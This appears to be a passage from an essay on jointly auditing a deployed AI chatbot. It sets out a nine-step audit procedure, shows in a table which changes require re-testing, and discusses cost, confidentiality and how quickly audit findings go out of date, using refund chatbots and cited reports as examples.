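### The audit, step by step

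The deployer is usually the best party to commission the joint audit, since it chooses the final configuration and knows the use. It should appoint one lead auditor, who can rely on other people's reports but signs the overall judgement. The auditor would then proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the claim.** "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to test. "At most 2% of Spanish refund conversations contradict the returns policy" is specific enough.
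2. **Map the route of a request.** Record who operates each component, which version and settings it uses, and what data, settings and duties cross each interface. Include any routers and backup providers.
3. **Collect the existing evidence.** Rewrite each test result, certificate or audit report as an assumption and a guarantee, with its date. List everything it excludes.
4. **Compare the two sides of every interface.** Mark each assumption as met, unmet or unknown, and look for loops and for exclusions that no other report covers.
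5. **Check the facts that suppliers have stated.** Test the endpoint against a reference model where possible, and compare logs from both sides of an interface for a sample of requests.
6. **Test the whole product under real conditions.** Use the actual languages, documents, prompts and tools, and include requests that should trigger each safeguard.
7. **Rehearse the duties.** Report a made-up incident to the shop's support desk and see whether it reaches the API provider and the developer. Ask each company who can switch the product off at night.
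8. **Issue the judgement.** State the claim, the configuration, the period, the evidence and the remaining gaps. A gap that affects the claim has to narrow it or prevent a favourable conclusion.
9. **Agree what will reopen the audit.** Name the company that must report each kind of change.

The auditor should not average the results into one score, because a well-run developer does not make up for a chatbot that gives wrong answers in Spanish. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

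Not every change needs a full audit:

| Change | Who reports it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developer to API provider, API provider to deployer | Steps 3 to 6 |
| New precision, template or serving software | API provider | Steps 4 to 6 for the affected interfaces |
| New system prompt, filter or retrieval method | Deployer | Steps 4 and 6 |
| New tool, or more power for an existing one | Deployer | Steps 2, 4, 6 and 7 |
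| New API provider or router | Deployer | Steps 2 to 7 |
| New language, group of users or purpose | Deployer | The whole audit, including who is legally responsible |
| Serious incident or unexplained rise in complaints | Whoever notices first | A trace of the failure, then the steps for whatever caused it |

The auditor can approve limits in advance for routine changes, such as a new price list. For example, an auditor who tested documents of up to 30,000 tokens could let the shop edit its policy as long as the policy stays below that length and the shop reruns a short fixed test each time.

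### Cost

The full procedure may cost a small company more than a wrong refund would. For the furniture shop, steps 1, 4 and 6 might be enough. Marking 150 conversations at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours. Software that screens job applicants should go through the full procedure, because a mistake can keep somebody from getting a job and the applicant may never learn of it. Mökander and colleagues likewise want governance and model audits for all developers but would use application audits more selectively.

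Sharing evidence reduces the cost further. If 1,000 deployers each send the same API provider a questionnaire, its staff have to answer 1,000 times. One report with clear assumptions could replace most of that work. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as low in cost, but rate testing the model itself as high in cost because it needs scarce specialists and has to be repeated. This makes it tempting to audit governance often and the model's behaviour rarely, although behaviour changes faster.

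### Confidentiality

Companies may also refuse to share what the lead auditor needs. Davis and colleagues reply that other industries have intellectual property too and still give auditors access. They cite a medical device programme whose harmonised audits give participating authorities full access to the audited systems.

Much of the comparison in step 4 can be done without revealing closely guarded secrets. A developer can disclose that it tested only English inputs of up to 2,000 tokens without revealing its weights or training data. For more sensitive matters, a company's internal auditors could inspect the evidence and answer the outside auditor's questions. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports mainly on the basis of Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions, without directly inspecting the underlying evidence. This protects secrets, but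 the conclusion is only as reliable as the answers. The lead auditor should record which assumptions an independent person has checked and which rely only on the company's statements.

### Audits that expire

The most serious objection may be that the next update makes the audit worthless. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor does not have to do further work after the date of the report, and the report must warn readers about the risk of applying its conclusions to later periods. Good results from earlier periods do not justify less testing in the next one.

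Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI model releases come about every 110 days, and they put a rapid audit review at six to eight weeks. A review that began on the day of a release would therefore take 38% to 51% of the time until the next one. They expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, assurance about surrounding systems such as logging and access controls more slowly, and assurance about governance most slowly. An auditor could therefore review governance once a year but test the model at each release.

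More frequent scheduled tests can still easily miss short-lived changes. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code lasted four days, so a test on one day each quarter would have had about a 4% chance of falling within that period. For the bug that deleted reasoning, which lasted 15 days, the chance would have been about 16%. Reopening the audit when something changes is better, but only if somebody reports the change, and the companies in these cases often did not realise that a change mattered.

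A deployer therefore also needs a small daily test of the live product, like the one suggested for the pharmacy. Testing twenty refund conversations could reveal a sudden collapse in accuracy, but not a rise in errors from 1% to 3%. To detect smaller changes, the deployer has to combine results over several weeks, and by then many customers may have had the wrong answer. If that is unacceptable, the deployer has to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as software that checks every refund against the order record.
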